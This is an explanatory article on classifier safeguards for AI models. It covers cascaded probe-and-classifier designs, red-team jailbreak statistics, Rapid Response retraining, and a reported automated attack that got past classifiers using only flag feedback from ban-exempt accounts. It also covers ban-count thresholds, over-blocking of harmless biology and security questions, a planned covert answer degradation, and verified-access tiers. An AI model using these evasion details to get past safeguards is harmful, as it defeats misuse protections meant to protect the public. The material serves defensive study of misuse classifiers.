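The first change was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Coded language is much easier to spot next to the request that set up the code. But this classifier took 50% more computing to run than the previous pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added one that needs less computing in front of it. This first-stage classifier checks everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. Its false alarms use some computing time but don't by themselves block anybody, so it can be oversensitive.

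In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which adds up weighted features much as an old spam filter does. Its features are numbers that the guarded model has already calculated while writing the answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, a small language model, and the system then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

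Suppose the threshold is zero. If the probe gives an answer a suspicious score of 1 and the second classifier gives it −2, the weighted total is −0.35 and the user gets the answer. The combination worked better than either classifier alone because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Testers attacked each version, this time with eight questions. In the table, an attack is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

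| Version | Computing cost relative to the previous pair | Serious attacks found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing cost is the clearest improvement. If the previous pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%. (The 40-fold saving in the paper's summary is relative to the exchange classifier.)

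The drop in false positives is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the previous pair of classifiers flagged only 0.073%. They measured the 0.05% over a month in which the final version checked real traffic without blocking it, much like the audit mode that Microsoft recommends. That figure includes any real attacks that were flagged, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%.

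The evidence that the final version is the most robust is weak. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. The paid testers also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found one, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

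### One observed attack, a thousand variants

Since determined attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, a company can also plan to repair its classifier quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example. They gave the defender one successful attack from each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote about a thousand imitations per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input classifier on these imitations and an equal number of harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

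This is a form of adversarial training that starts from attacks somebody has already used. Averaged over three language models, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. For altered versions of the strategies, such as a different code for hiding the request, the reduction was 93.6%. When the researchers repeated the one example of each strategy instead of using a thousand imitations, 12% of the attacks in the two tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the imitations.

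They also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks, much like antivirus signatures. The patterns worked well against further attacks of the same kind but much less well against the altered versions.

Rapid Response worked well on mutated inputs, at least those in the test. The defender had seen an example of every strategy, so the test did not cover zero-day inputs. Success on mutated inputs may not carry over to them, since Zaro's network classifiers performed much better against altered attacks than against new kinds. Peng and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows how the defender responds may be able to design attacks that evade the response.

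Rapid Response requires the company to notice the first successful attack and be able to survive it. Peng and colleagues consider the method better suited to misuse that takes a long series of requests than to cases where one answer could do serious harm.

Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in the summer of 2026, after a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about the attack when it trained the classifier, so the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new attacks.

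### How many flags before a ban

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 using only information about whether each probe was flagged. The attack sent 660,000 to 800,000 probes from accounts exempt from bans. UK AISI recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Such monitoring is a kind of stateful detection, and the simplest version counts how often the classifier flags each account. If a company bans accounts after ten flags, an attacker whose probes set off 100,000 flags would need 10,000 accounts. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests a year, at a flag rate of 0.05%, would average one flag every two years and almost certainly never reach ten. But flag rates vary by topic, and at the 3.4% rate that Sharma and colleagues measured for chemistry questions,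 a chemistry teacher would reach ten flags after about 300 questions.

As a milder response than a ban, OpenAI has rerouted flagged accounts to a less capable model, and it lets users regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, that it may sometimes flag legitimate work or even activity unrelated to security. Because the whole account is rerouted, one false alarm also affects the user's later requests, however harmless. OpenAI planned to move away from account-level checks.

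When a classifier flags an individual request to Fable 5, Anthropic reroutes it to an older model and tells the user about the switch. An honest user with a harmless question gets a slightly worse answer, which is much better than a refusal. But an attacker learns as much from the notice as from a refusal, since both reveal that the request was flagged.

### "What is protein?"

At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that over 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% in Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many requests. In a session of 100 requests, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag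 is 4.9%. Fable's classifiers also cover far more than weapons, including much everyday work in biology and computer security.

Users soon found cases where the safeguards' response was hard to justify. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. *Claude Fable 5* (ilsoftware.it) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Security researchers had already complained in April that Anthropic's programming tool was blocking work it had allowed days earlier, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

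Anthropic has since reduced the number of interruptions, though not steadily:

- In August, an update cut switches to the older model for biology questions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).
- In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 explained that Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and would therefore keep blocking some harmless requests. It still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.
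- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a larger drop for security (60%) than for biology (40%), as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before.

The September decision makes sense because a more capable model makes each missed attack more harmful, which justifies a lower threshold.

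Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard. When a request appeared to be about developing advanced AI models, Anthropic planned to make the answer worse without telling the user. This hides even the classifier's decision, so an attacker can't easily tell whether rewording a request helped. But academics measuring the model's abilities can't tell whether their requests set off the classifier either. Critics objected so strongly that Anthropic dropped the plan the day after launch and instead switched such requests to another model openly.

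In the explanation that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic acknowledges that hiding the safeguard had advantages. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that making it visible would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved. Honest users were therefore interrupted more often, but they could at least tell when they had been given a worse answer.

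### Different limits for people the company knows

Whether to block a question can depend on who asks it. Suppose that answering a malicious user is 999 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, so that blocking makes sense whenever the chance of malice exceeds 0.1%. If 1% of the anonymous users who ask how to test a particular exploit are malicious, the company should block them all, but it should answer verified security professionals who ask the same question if only 0.01% of them are malicious. A classifier that reads only the request cannot distinguish the two groups, because their words are identical.

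Both companies now use this approach. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Anthropic's description of its Cyber Verification Program, anybody can use its general models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. Professionals whose work is blocked can apply for fewer restrictions, and since October the programme has had three levels of access.

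OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members at the highest levels could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, it planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced security work first and other defenders later.

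Verification takes time, and not everyone is eligible. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked during security work and waiting a few days for approval. That delay is a nuisance for a planned project, but it makes verification useless to somebody investigating a break-in that night. Anthropic's programme also excludes users on its free plan, who may include students and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

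Trusted access also makes some accounts much more valuable to steal, because an attacker who gets into a verified security firm's account would face weaker classifiers. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms required members to let the company retain their data, which would at least allow it to investigate misuse afterwards. But some security firms handle clients' secrets and may have promised not to let anyone else store them. Those firms would have to choose between keeping that promise and having fewer requests blocked.
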